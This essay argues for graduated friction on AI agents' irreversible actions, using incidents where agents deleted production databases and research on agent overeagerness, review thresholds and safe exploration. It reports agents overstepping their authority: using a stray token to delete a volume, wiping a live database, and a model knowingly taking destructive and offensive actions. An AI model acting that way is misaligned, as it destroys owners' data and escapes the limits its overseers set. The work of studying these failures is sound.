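# Graduated friction on irreversible actions while AI agents are new to an environment

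## What graduated friction is and which failures it targets

Graduated friction limits what an AI agent can do in a computer system that is new to it. An agent is an AI model that can act, for example by running commands or moving money, as well as write text. The agent may read files and make easily reversible changes from the start. Permanent actions, such as deleting a database, carry a penalty, take effect only after a delay, or need someone's approval. These obstacles shrink as the agent shows that it understands the system and increase if it shows the opposite. Employers similarly put new staff on probation, and licensing authorities place restrictions on new drivers. The question has become practical for AI agents because people now give them access to live systems, where one misunderstanding can destroy data that a business depends on.

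### Two deleted databases

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental firms use for reservations and customer records. The founder, Jer Crane, described the incident about thirty hours later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system that developers use for testing, separate from the live production system that customers depend on. It encountered a credential mismatch and chose to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. To do this, it searched for an API token, a string that programs use as a password, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it also permitted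 deleting volumes. The agent sent Railway a single request, which required no confirmation. Nine seconds later the production data was gone, apparently with its backups. The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old.

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume. Aquino (2026), who interviewed Crane, adds in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* that the volume had the same name in both. Futurism cautioned that Crane's account relies heavily on this self-diagnosis. The caution is fair, because a model's explanation of its command can be plausible without matching what led to it. The request and the token are established facts, but the guess about staging is likely but unproven.

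Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He confirms the request and the stray token but disagrees with Crane on two points. Crane wrote that every Railway token has full powers. Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed and this one had the widest scope, though he concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious. Crane also believed the backups were destroyed, but Abdelwahab says that the deletion made them look unavailable and that Railway keeps separate copies off site. On 27 April Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data (Tom's Hardware, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, 2026).

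A second case followed on 28 July. The closest record to a first-hand account is the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), which summarises and excerpts the developer's Reddit post. A Claude Opus 5 agent was repairing the structure of a personal project's database with Prisma, a database tool. It ran a command that compares two versions of the structure, and supplied the address of the live database as the "shadow database". Will Madden, who leads engineering on Prisma's open-source software, explains in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (2026) that a shadow database is scratch space, which Prisma wipes at the start of every run without asking. The run wiped all 22 tables. The developer, who had given the agent access to production, later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

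Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, the most detailed news account, says the agent mistook the production database for a temporary one. The command alone does not establish this. The agent may have believed the address led to a test database, or it may have known the database was live but not that this setting causes a wipe. Testers would have needed different questions to catch each error beforehand. Such cases have continued. In October, Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, reported that an agent had deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality series.

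### Agents, environments and what an agent believes about them

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions. Here the word means the model together with its instructions, memory and tools, because the same model can be harmless in one set-up and dangerous in another. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined 695 documented incidents and found that what people can know, stop and undo when an agent fails depends heavily on how it is deployed. For example, Opus 4.6 could not have deleted Crane's volume if its token had covered only web domains.

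An agent's environment is everything its actions can affect, including files, databases, accounts and people. At PocketOS, the agent's task was in staging, but once it had the token, its environment included the whole Railway account and, through that account, the customers at rental counters on Saturday morning.

An agent's environment model is what it believes about all this: what exists, who owns it, what each action does and what someone could restore afterwards. An irreversible action is one whose effects nobody can undo with the means available, or only at a cost far above that of the action itself. The phrase "with the means available" matters. In April 2026 a Railway customer who deleted a volume from the company's dashboard had 48 hours to change their mind, while the same deletion through the API took effect at once. When another customer lost a volume through the API on 13 April,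 a Railway employee replied in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that the deletion was immediate and permanent. Eleven days later PocketOS lost its volume by the same route and got the data back, because Railway stepped in. That deletion still counts as irreversible under the definition: the request took seconds, and the recovery took the hosting company until the third day. (Finer classes of reversibility come later.)

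Research on learning agents describes the same ideas in terms of decision processes. The state $s$ is the situation at a given moment, including which volumes exist, which application uses each, and where the backups are. An action $a$ is something the agent can do, such as send the deletion request. The transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to the new state $s'$. A reward is a number that measures how good an outcome is, and a policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action based on what it has seen. The agent does not know $P$ and usually sees only part of $s$, so its environment model is its estimate of $P$ and $s$. An action is irreversible if no practical sequence of further actions leads back to the earlier state.

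An invented example shows why the estimate matters so much. Suppose two agents have the same rewards and choose in the same way, with a repaired staging environment worth +1 and a lost production database worth −1,000. An agent that puts the chance of hitting production at 1% expects 0.99 − 10, or about −9, from deleting the volume, so it leaves the volume alone. An agent that puts the chance at 0.01% expects about +0.9, so it deletes the volume. If the volume is the production one, the second agent destroys the database because its estimate was wrong, and no one could have predicted this from its goals.

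### The proposal

Friction is anything that stands between an agent's decision to act and the action's effect, and it takes three forms. A limit or added step restricts the action or makes it more work. For example, the agent might be allowed only a few deletions, or have to make and test a backup before each one. A delay postpones the effect and so creates a recovery window in which someone can still cancel, like the 48 hours on Railway's dashboard. An approval requirement holds the action until a person, or another system with the authority to approve it, agrees.

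$F(a, H)$ is the friction on action $a$, where $H$ is the evidence so far about the agent's model of this environment. Graduated friction is the policy of setting $F$ high for irreversible actions when $H$ is empty, lowering it as $H$ shows that the agent is right about the things $a$ affects, and raising it again if $H$ worsens. Reversible actions carry little friction or none. The period of extra friction is the agent's probation. $H$ includes the track record, which is the logged history of what the agent did in this environment and how it turned out; the rest can come from testing the agent directly. The user or owner also sets an authority ceiling, a limit that no track record can raise. For example, a token for managing domains should never allow an agent to delete volumes, however well the agent has behaved.

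Fixed limits, $F(a)$, are simpler because they depend only on the action. Railway adopted one after the PocketOS deletion, and every deletion through its API now waits 48 hours, whether the caller is new or established. According to Madden, Prisma 8 has no reset command at all. A fixed 48-hour delay would have been enough to save PocketOS's database, so that incident did not require a limit that eases over time. The added complexity of graduated friction is justified only where a permanent limit is too much of a burden, such as when an agent legitimately deletes test databases dozens of times a day, or when one person receives so many approval requests that they stop reading them.

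Limits that ease with time alone, $F(a, t)$, have the opposite defect. An agent that has spent a month editing web pages has learned nothing about storage volumes, and its owner has learned nothing about how it would treat one. Current practice is often looser still. Anthropic found that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it run without approvals more often as they gained experience with the product. This reflects their comfort with the tool, which may be well founded, but that comfort carries over unchanged to a database the agent has never seen.

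### Four causes of dangerous actions

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes the product's permission system, distinguishes four reasons why agents do damage, and a wrong model of the environment is only one of them.

The proposal best fits honest mistakes, in which the agent misjudges what its action will affect. It might mistake a shared resource for a test one, or somebody else's branch of the code for its own. In an example adapted from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to cancel "my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name. An agent that knew who owned each job would not have done so.

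Overeagerness means that the agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve, for example by using a credential it happened to find or removing something that was in the way. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define this formally in *Overeager Coding Agents*. Let $A$ be the set of actions that the request authorises, explicitly or implicitly. An action is overeager if it lies outside $A$ and either changes something in the environment or reads from a location on a list of sensitive ones. An agent can therefore be overeager without holding any false belief. In one experiment, the researchers gave Claude Code paired tasks that differed only in whether the prompt stated the permitted scope. The agent overstepped in 17.1% of runs without that statement and 0.0% with it. The files were the same in both versions, so the agent lacked information about its authority rather than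 about the files.

These two causes can overlap. In another of Qu and colleagues' scenarios, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder that contains some rubbish and an old-looking file with the only copy of the production credentials. Three of four agent products deleted that file. The paper classes this as a failure to infer authorisation, but an agent that knew it was destroying the only copy might well have stopped. Both causes were also present in the PocketOS case. The agent would probably have spared the database if it had had a correct belief about the volume, but it would still have been using a token nobody had given it for that purpose.

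Evidence from newer AI models suggests that a better environment model would not cure overeagerness, even if it included what the user wants. In its assessment of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that analysis of its internal workings indicates it is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive.

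The third cause is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page or file and the agent follows them. The fourth is misalignment, in which the agent pursues a goal of its own. Better knowledge of the environment fixes neither and could make both worse, because an agent serving the wrong goal does more harm when it understands its environment. Anthropic wrote in the auto mode account that it did not currently see misalignment in practice, but its later report on cybersecurity incidents described actions it called misaligned. Claude Mythos 5 had taken offensive actions on the real internet while stating in its reasoning that it believed it was in a simulation. That mistaken belief may not fully explain the actions, because when Anthropic edited the transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real, the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and attacked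 anyway. Anthropic considered the misalignment narrow in scope because the models never stopped trying to solve the exercise they had been given.

Friction works whatever the cause of a harmful action, because a blocked deletion destroys nothing. Qu and colleagues' comparison of products suggests that it works against overeagerness. OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, depending on the model it used, compared with 5.4% to 27.7% for three products with more permissive defaults. The products differ in other ways, so the asking may not explain the whole gap. Whether to ease friction, however, depends on the type of failure. Evidence that an agent understands a database is a reason to worry less about honest mistakes with that database, but it reveals little about whether the agent will overreach and nothing about whether an attacker can hijack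 it. Lowering every defence because of such evidence means trusting the agent on points that nobody has checked.

It is unclear how much of the trouble comes from mistaken beliefs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced faults in recorded agent runs to their origin and found that wrong decisions made with adequate information were the largest class, at 42%, while misread or dropped observations made up 11%. Most of those faults were not destructive, and the runs involved no humans, so the proportions may not hold for failures such as deleted databases, but they make it hard to assume that ignorance is the main cause. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found both patterns in coding agents, which acted before reading code that their changes depended on and also altered things outside the task, touching unrelated files in up to 21.5% of file-management runs.

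### How often agents do irreversible or unauthorised things

Irreversible actions are a small part of what agents do. For its February 2026 study, Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running a command or sending a message) from customers of its public API. Only 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible, so friction confined to such actions would not affect more than 99% of calls. Even at that rate, an agent making 100 calls would have a 55% chance of making at least one irreversible call if such calls occurred at random.

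The figure is uncertain. Claude labelled the calls, and privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand. Some of the calls probably came from tests or simulations. The figure measures permanence rather than damage, since an email to a customer counts as irreversible. A classifier that sees one call at a time also cannot check the facts that decide whether a deletion is final, such as the difference between Railway's dashboard and its API.

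Overstepping is far more common, at least in tests. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds 286 tasks from 44 real cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions. Each task specifies the user's request, what counts as completing it, and one or more actions that the request does not authorise. The sandbox leaves those actions technically possible, but there is always a way to finish without them. Agents did something unauthorised in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, which covered four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three software frameworks. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations. Overall, it was nearly the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) as at high (19.1%). In matched pairs of tasks, agents took unauthorised actions more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than under malicious injections (17.6%).

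Zhang and colleagues built their tasks around situations already known to cause overstepping, so they go too far in concluding that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep on one of them. *SNARE* (2026) found almost the same rate, 19.51%, but the same reservation applies because it generates scenarios designed to draw out overeager behaviour in coding agents. Multiplying Zhang and colleagues' 19.2% by Anthropic's 0.8% would not give a rate of unauthorised permanent damage. The 19.2% measures whether agents exceeded their authority, not whether their actions could be reversed, and over a third of the violations came from tasks where the unauthorised action did no direct harm to safety or privacy.

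Agents consulted the user before finishing a task in fewer than a third of runs. They overstepped in 14.0% of those runs and 21.6% of the others. The association held after adjusting for model, framework, reasoning effort and subject area. But the agents chose when to ask, so the comparison cannot show what would happen if a system forced them to.

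## When friction costs less than the mistakes it prevents

Friction slows every action it applies to, and most of those actions were right. Someone who approves eight deletions a day spends time on all eight, though perhaps one in fifty would have done damage. Whether the check is worth the time depends on how often the agent is wrong, how much harm a mistake does and how many mistakes the check catches. Much of the reasoning comes from economists who studied forests and motorways in the 1970s.

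### The value of waiting

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers land that a planner can preserve or develop. Development is permanent, and its consequences become clear only later. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) considers a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Henry showed that planners who replace an uncertain future with its average choose the permanent option too often.

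Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a compact derivation with two periods. In the first, the planner develops the land ($d=1$) or preserves it ($d=0$). If the land is still there in the second, the planner chooses again. $B_1(d)$ is the benefit in the first period and $B_2(d,\theta)$ the benefit in the second, where $\theta$ is something the planner will learn in between, such as whether the forest shelters a rare species. A planner who expects to learn $\theta$ values preservation at

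$$\hat V(0)=B_1(0)+E[\max\{B_2(0,\theta),\,B_2(1,\theta)\}],$$

because the better choice will be clear by then. A planner who settles both periods today, using averages, values it at

$$V^*(0)=B_1(0)+\max\{E[B_2(0,\theta)],\,E[B_2(1,\theta)]\}.$$

Choosing after learning $\theta$ is on average at least as good as choosing before, so $\hat V(0) \ge V^*(0)$. Developing immediately has the same value in both calculations because it leaves nothing to choose later. The difference $\hat V(0)-V^*(0)$ is the option value of waiting, which economists also call quasi-option value. It does not depend on risk aversion.

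In the earlier example of the two agents, the confident agent put the chance of hitting production at 0.01% and expected about +0.9 from deleting the volume. If it could first check which volume it was about to delete, it would go ahead only if the deletion was harmless, and would expect almost exactly +1, the full value of the repair. The option value of the check is about 0.1, so by its own estimate the agent should check whenever doing so would reduce the task's value by less than a tenth. The cautious agent, which put the chance at 1% and left the volume alone, would expect +0.99 with a check, because it could finish the job in the 99% of cases where deletion is safe.

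The confident agent undervalues checking because it calculates the value from the same mistaken belief that makes the deletion dangerous. If the true chance of a mistake is 1%, the check is worth 10 (1% of the 1,000 at stake), a hundred times the agent's estimate. This is a reason for someone else to decide when a new agent must check.

*Metis AI* (2026) goes further and argues that systems built to maximise expected value have a structural bias towards irreversible action. But in Fisher's derivation, both planners maximise expected value, and one goes wrong only because it leaves out the choice it could make later. An agent with sound probabilities that includes "find out first" among its options does not have this bias.

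A permanent action can still be justified once option value is taken into account. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, quote Arrow and Fisher's reminder that "the effect of irreversibility is to reduce the benefits", which the planner then weighs against costs as usual. In their model, waiting is right only when the expected loss from the bad outcome exceeds the gain from acting one period sooner. *Option Value and Flexibility* points out that the 1974 result assumes preferences that add up across periods, a restriction that the economist Larry Epstein emphasised in 1980. A yes-or-no choice such as deleting a volume is close to the original problem, but a choice of degree, such as how large a payment to make, may not be. People seem to follow the logic in simple settings. In a laboratory experiment, Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility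 Effect*, found strong support for Henry's prediction that those who expect more information take a less irreversible position today.

Waiting has this value only if information is coming. The OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis lists an opportunity to learn as a requirement, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. Fisher and Hanemann distinguish information that arrives whether or not one acts from information that only acting can produce. An oil company may have to drill a well to find out whether there is oil, which strengthens the case for some drilling. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) makes a similar distinction for companies adopting AI, between waiting, which keeps their options open but builds no capability, and running a pilot project, which produces learning specific to the organisation.

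A new agent can learn most of what it needs to know without taking the dangerous action. It can read the configuration to see which application uses a volume, ask the owner, or run the command on a copy. A 48-hour delay provides none of this information unless someone checks during that time. Some things can be learned only by acting, such as how customers will react to a message. In that case, the sensible friction is to send the message to a small batch of customers first.

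### The review threshold

Review is one way to buy information before an irreversible action. Let $e$ be the probability that the action the agent proposes is a mistake, $L$ the loss if a mistake goes through, $c$ the cost of reviewing one action, and $d$ the catch rate, meaning the share of mistakes that the reviewer stops. Without review the expected cost of the action is $eL$. With review it is $c+(1-d)eL$: the reviewer's time plus the mistakes that slip past. Review is cheaper when

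$$d\,e\,L>c,\qquad\text{that is, when } e>e^*=\frac{c}{dL}.$$

If a mistake costs \$5,000, a review costs \$20 and the reviewer catches 90% of mistakes, the threshold error rate $e^*$ is 20/4,500, or 0.44%. Review saves money when the agent is wrong more than about once in 225 irreversible actions.

Weather forecasters have used the same rule for a century. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* traces it to Ångström in 1922. Under this rule, a road authority should grit the roads when the probability of ice exceeds the cost of gritting divided by the loss that gritting prevents. Published estimates of that ratio include 0.125 for winter gritting and 0.03 for drying raisins. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) applies the rule to AI answers. A human should review an answer with a 30% chance of being faulty if review costs 20% of the loss it would prevent, but not if it costs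 40%.

Reviewers can also introduce errors. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a version of the rule for software that reads figures from financial documents. In this version, a fixed share $r$ of items is wrong after review, however few were wrong before, so review is worthwhile only when $e>r+c/L$. Review therefore doesn't help an agent that errs less often than its reviewer, even if $c=0$. Which version fits an agent depends on what its reviewer is allowed to do. A reviewer who edits a deletion command can turn a correct deletion into a wrong one, but one who can only approve or refuse it cannot.

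Refusing a right action has its own cost. Let $f$ be the chance that the reviewer rejects an action that was right, and $w$ the cost of that rejection in lost or repeated work. Review now pays when $deL>c+(1-e)fw$, and the threshold becomes

$$e^*=\frac{c+fw}{dL+fw}.$$

If the reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of right actions at \$200 each, the threshold in the example rises from 0.44% to 0.67%.

Automated review is worthwhile even when mistakes are rarer, because each check costs so little. Anthropic's approver for Claude Code wrongly blocks 0.4% of real traffic and misses 17% of real overeager actions, according to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*. If such a check cost ten cents and the other figures stayed the same, it would break even at one mistake in about 4,600 actions. The miss rate might be different for honest mistakes about an unfamiliar system, but automated checks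 are so much cheaper than human approval that they should probably stay in place long after human approval has ended.

The formula treats each action separately, although one mistake can lead to others. An agent that wrongly records a volume as unused may act on that note for weeks. In the model in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a share $a$ of actions goes unreviewed, and each unreviewed action has an expected harm of $h(1+\beta a)$, where $\beta$ measures how far errors spread through other unreviewed actions. If $\beta=0$, the best policy is to review everything when $h$ exceeds the cost of review and nothing otherwise. If $\beta$ is positive, some review can be worthwhile even when $h$ is below that cost. In the worked cases, about a fifth of an agent's actions should be reviewed when $h$ is about a third of the review cost, and 92% when $h$ is 80% of it. The exact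 shares depend on $\beta$, which an owner would find hard to estimate for a new agent.

Each review also causes more delay when reviewers are busier. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models a team that checks AI output as a queue. Average waiting time grows with $\rho/(1-\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the share of the team's capacity in use. This factor rises from 1 at 50% capacity to 9 at 90%. Because time spent on one item delays the others, a reviewer who minimises total cost will let more low- and medium-risk items through unread and check the rest less carefully. This result comes from a model, not from observing reviewers, but it is a reason to keep routine actions out of the queue. Every needless approval raises $c$ for the approvals that matter and probably lowers $d$.

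*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) shows that when review capacity is fixed, the cheapest policy sends reviewers the cases with the largest expected saving. Here, that saving is the catch rate times the chance of a mistake times the loss it would cause, minus the cost of review ($deL-c$). These aren't always the cases most likely to be mistakes. With a 90% catch rate, reviewing a 5% chance of a \$200 mistake prevents \$9 of expected loss, while reviewing a 1% chance of a \$5,000 mistake prevents \$45.

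Current practice does not clearly work this way. Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Complexity is not the same as risk, though mistakes are presumably more likely on complex tasks. Part of Anthropic's explanation is that approving every step becomes harder as the number of steps grows.

### A 90-day example

Suppose an agent starts work in a system it has never seen and takes eight irreversible actions a day. At the 0.8% rate that Anthropic estimated, this corresponds to about 1,000 tool calls a day. A mistake costs \$5,000, a review costs \$20 and the reviewer catches 90% of mistakes, as above. On the first day 2% of the agent's irreversible actions are mistakes, and the rate halves every ten days as the agent learns the system:

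$$e_t=0.02\times 2^{-t/10},$$

where $t$ is the number of days since the start. All these inputs are illustrative. In particular, the steady halving is an assumption chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, and a real agent might improve in jumps or not at all.

The agent's error rate falls below the 0.44% threshold after about 22 days. The table gives the expected cost of reviewers' time plus damage over 90 days for this agent and for one whose error rate stays at 2%.

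| Policy | Agent that learns | Agent that does not learn |
|---|---:|---:|
| No review | \$11,900 | \$72,000 |
| Review for all 90 days | \$15,600 | \$21,600 |
| Review for the first 22 days | \$7,000 | \$59,700 |

For the agent that learns, permanent review is the worst of the three policies. It costs \$14,400 in reviewers' time and still lets through about \$1,200 of damage. Temporary review costs \$3,520 in time, and the expected damage is about \$900 during the 22 days and \$2,600 afterwards.

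Stopping friction on day 22 is a mistake for the agent that does not learn, because its expected damage over the remaining 68 days is \$54,400. The decision to remove friction therefore has to depend on evidence about the agent, since a fixed schedule would remove it on the same day for both agents.

The two possible errors are also very unequal. Reviewing the learning agent for too long wastes about \$8,600, and releasing the other too early wastes about \$38,100. An owner who had to commit in advance to either 22 days or all 90, with no way to tell which agent they had, should choose permanent review if the chance of a non-learner exceeded about 18%. Evidence is valuable because it lets the owner avoid that choice, but 22 days do not supply much of it. Over that period the learning agent would attempt about 1.9 mistakes on average and the other about 3.5, and there is a 13% chance that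 the agent that does not learn would attempt one or none. (How long a track record has to be is a question for later.)

A careless reviewer shortens the period in which review is worth paying for, even though the agent is just as dangerous as before. If the reviewer catches only 30% of mistakes, the threshold rises to 20/1,500, or 1.33%, and the learning agent's error rate falls below it after about six days. Six days of this review save only about \$260 compared with no review. If the owner kept to the 22-day schedule without noticing how little the reviewer caught, the total cost would be about \$12,600, more than with no review. The sensible response is usually to find a better check.

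The size of the loss matters just as much. If $L$ were \$50,000, review would save more than it cost until about day 55. If a tested snapshot cut $L$ to \$500, the threshold would be 4.4%, and human review would cost more than it saved even on the first day.

### Losses without a price, losses to others and costly delays

Richardson notes that the weather version of the rule assumes the user can put a number on the consequences and cares only about the average over many occasions. Both assumptions can fail for an agent with access to a small company's only database. PocketOS could not have spread the loss of its customer records over a thousand similar companies. Other losses, such as the only recordings of someone who has died, have no agreed price. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2018) calls a loss irreparable when nothing can restore the earlier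 situation, or when whatever can be done is not enough. He argues that it often makes sense to give something up to keep things as they are while new information comes in.

That principle does not settle how large the premium should be. An owner who cannot set it can instead limit the probability of the loss directly. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) describes a gate that lets an agent proceed only if the expected loss is acceptable and the probability of a loss above a set size is below a cap. The owner must decide which losses are intolerable, but does not have to put a value on each. Suppose an owner will accept at most a 1-in-10,000 chance of such a loss per action. On its first day the agent in the example is wrong 2% of the time, and a reviewer who catches 90% of mistakes leaves a risk of 0.2%, twenty times the cap. Requiring approval is therefore not enough, and the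 action has to stay off limits or be made reversible. With review, the learning agent would meet the cap only after about 43 days.

The person who sets the friction may not count losses to other people. Suppose each mistake in the example costs the owner \$5,000 and their customers another \$45,000. An owner who counts only their own losses will still stop reviewing on day 22, although review is worth its cost until day 55 when the customers' losses are included. Stopping early saves the owner about \$3,200 and adds about \$18,900 to the customers' expected losses. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that irreversible tasks with real-world side effects, such as financial trades and external emails, need stricter controls on authority and liability than reversible tasks, but they do not offer a way to price the harm to outsiders. The owner's error is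 in $L$, so a better estimate of $e$ would not help. Either the owner must be held responsible for the customers' losses, or someone who represents the customers must have a say in when the limits ease.

Sometimes delay does permanent damage. Suppose an agent sees an intruder copying customer records and proposes to delete the account the intruder is using. If waiting for approval means \$2,000 of further loss whenever the agent is right, that sum replaces $fw$ in the formula, and the threshold rises from 0.44% to 31%. The agent should then act at once unless it is wrong almost a third of the time. Climate policy involves the same tradeoff between waiting and acting. In a simplified model in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), waiting can be best when learning is fast and the climate changes slowly, but early action is better when learning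 is slow and a tipping point may be near.

*Adding important nuances to preserve option value arguments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests asking how far a similar action later could still bring similar benefits with similarly little harm. Old test databases can nearly always be cleaned up later just as well, and a day's delay does almost no harm. The intruder's copying has to be stopped immediately, but the agent could do that by suspending the account, which is easy to undo, and wait for approval before deleting it.

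## Learning a new environment when some mistakes are permanent

The 90-day example assumed that an agent makes fewer mistakes as it gets to know a system, but did not specify how the agent learns. In reinforcement learning, a common method, an agent tries actions, receives rewards and comes to prefer the actions that earn more reward. This trial and error works badly when a mistake is permanent, because the agent learns to avoid the mistake only after the damage is done. Theorists have worked out conditions under which an agent can still learn safely, and in their strongest results it can ask for help less and less often.

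### Heaven or Hell

Suppose an agent faces two actions it has never tried. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no information about which is which. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

Researchers measure learning by regret, the reward an agent loses compared with a reference such as the best policy. If Heaven gives a reward of 1 per step and Hell gives 0, an agent that chooses wrongly has a regret of about $T$ after $T$ steps. A good learning algorithm keeps regret sublinear, meaning that it grows more slowly than $T$, so the average regret per step shrinks towards zero.

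No algorithm can guarantee that here. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) shows why by adding a second environment in which the two actions are swapped. The agent has the same information in both environments before it chooses, so it must take the first action with the same probability $p$ in both. It then expects to lose about $pT$ in one environment and $(1-p)T$ in the other, so its expected loss is at least about $T/2$ in one of them. A more intelligent agent would do no better, because it would have the same information.

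Most guarantees in reinforcement learning don't address permanent mistakes. Many cover only environments where the agent can get from any state to any other, and so recover from any mistake. Others assume that someone returns the agent to the start after each attempt. A third kind compares the agent only with what was still possible from its current state, so an agent trapped where every action is equally bad counts as performing perfectly. Kosoy adds that algorithms built to learn a broad enough range of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they explore partly at random.

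These assumptions suit a staging database that a developer can rebuild in a minute. In production, an agent needs a way to learn about a dangerous action without taking it.

### Exploring only where a return is likely

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, start from the behaviour of a skier who stays out of a valley that has no lift. Their agent has a home state $s_0$ and beliefs about how the environment works. Someone may recall it at a random time $T$, when it will be in some state $S_T$. A policy for exploring is $\delta$-safe if there is a single return policy $\pi_r$ for which

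$$\Pr(\text{the agent reaches } s_0 \text{ from } S_T \text{ by following } \pi_r)\ \ge\ \delta.$$

The probability covers both chance events and the agent's uncertainty about the environment. The designer sets the safety level $\delta$, and the agent explores as usefully as it can within that limit.

The definition requires a single return policy because an agent can know that a way back exists without knowing which way it is. For example, an agent might have an encrypted backup and two keys, one that opens the backup and one that wipes it, without knowing which is which. If it deletes the original, one of the keys will recover the data, but the agent has only an even chance of choosing that key.

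Deciding whether any $\delta$-safe policy exists is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every large case in reasonable time. Moldovan and Abbeel prove this by turning a standard logic puzzle into a map. The route home passes through one junction for each condition in the puzzle, and each junction has three doors that may be open or shut. The agent has some chance of getting home only if a consistent setting of the doors satisfies every condition. A method that could always decide quickly whether the agent can return would therefore also solve the puzzle quickly.

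Their practical algorithm uses a stricter test that is easier to compute. It replaces the agent's many possible pictures of the environment with their average, then subtracts a penalty for uncertainty about each action:

$$\sigma_{s,a}=\sum_{s'}E\big[\min(0,\;P(s'\mid s,a)-\bar P(s'\mid s,a))\big],$$

where $\bar P$ is the average transition probability. The penalty is zero when the agent is sure of the odds. If it thinks a move either always works or never works, with even chances of each, the penalty is −0.5, which cancels the 50% chance of success. The result is a lower bound on the true chance of return under the agent's beliefs. The algorithm therefore never accepts a policy that fails the original test, though it rejects some that would pass. In one small test it overestimated the chance of getting stuck by a factor of two.

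Moldovan and Abbeel tried the algorithm on a simulated rover crossing 2 km by 1 km of real Martian terrain. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so it could enter craters that it could not leave. They scored each run by how much the rover reduced uncertainty about ground height within 15,000 steps. Exploration without a safety rule scored 3,214, because the rover soon got stuck in a crater. The score was 7,680 at a safety level of 0.98, 12,660 at 0.90, and 35,975 at 0.70. All three safety levels therefore produced more knowledge than unsafe exploration, although a level of 0.70 accepts up to a 30% chance of being unable to return. A simpler version that used the average transition probabilities without the penalty did as badly as unsafe exploration, even at 0.98.

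For an agent working on a database, the home state is the database as the agent found it, and returning to it usually means restoring a tested backup. The weak point is that the agent's own beliefs determine the probability of return, so a deletion based on a wrong guess, like the one at PocketOS, might well be allowed.

### Permissions that expand with knowledge

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, come closer to graduated friction, because their agent has an explicit set of permitted states that grows. Each state $s$ has a safety value $r(s)$ that must stay above a threshold $h$. The agent begins in a few states that somebody knows to be safe. It can measure $r$, with some error, wherever it goes, and it assumes that $r$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. If it is confident that a state $s'$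 has a safety value of at least $l(s')$, it can classify another state $s$ as safe without visiting it whenever

$$l(s')-L\,d(s,s')\ \ge\ h,$$

where $d(s,s')$ is the distance between them. For instance, if the threshold is 3, the lower bound at a visited spot is 5 and safety changes by at most 1 per metre, everything within two metres is safe.

A safe state joins the permitted set only if the agent can reach it from the existing set and return through safe states. The agent then finds the permitted states where a measurement might enlarge the set, goes to the one it is least certain about, measures it and repeats. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent never enters an unsafe state and, after a finite number of measurements, has explored everything it could safely reach, to within a chosen accuracy.

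In a test on a simulated 120 by 70 metre patch of Martian ground with a steep hill and a crater, the algorithm explored over 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 rounds of measurement. A version that did not check for a way back soon got stuck, and one that ignored steepness eventually attempted an unsafe slope. A third version, which did not look for states that would enlarge the permitted set, stayed safe but covered little ground. The test used looser safety margins than the theorem requires and settings tuned to make the exploration both safe and useful, so it supports the method more than the theorem's guarantee.

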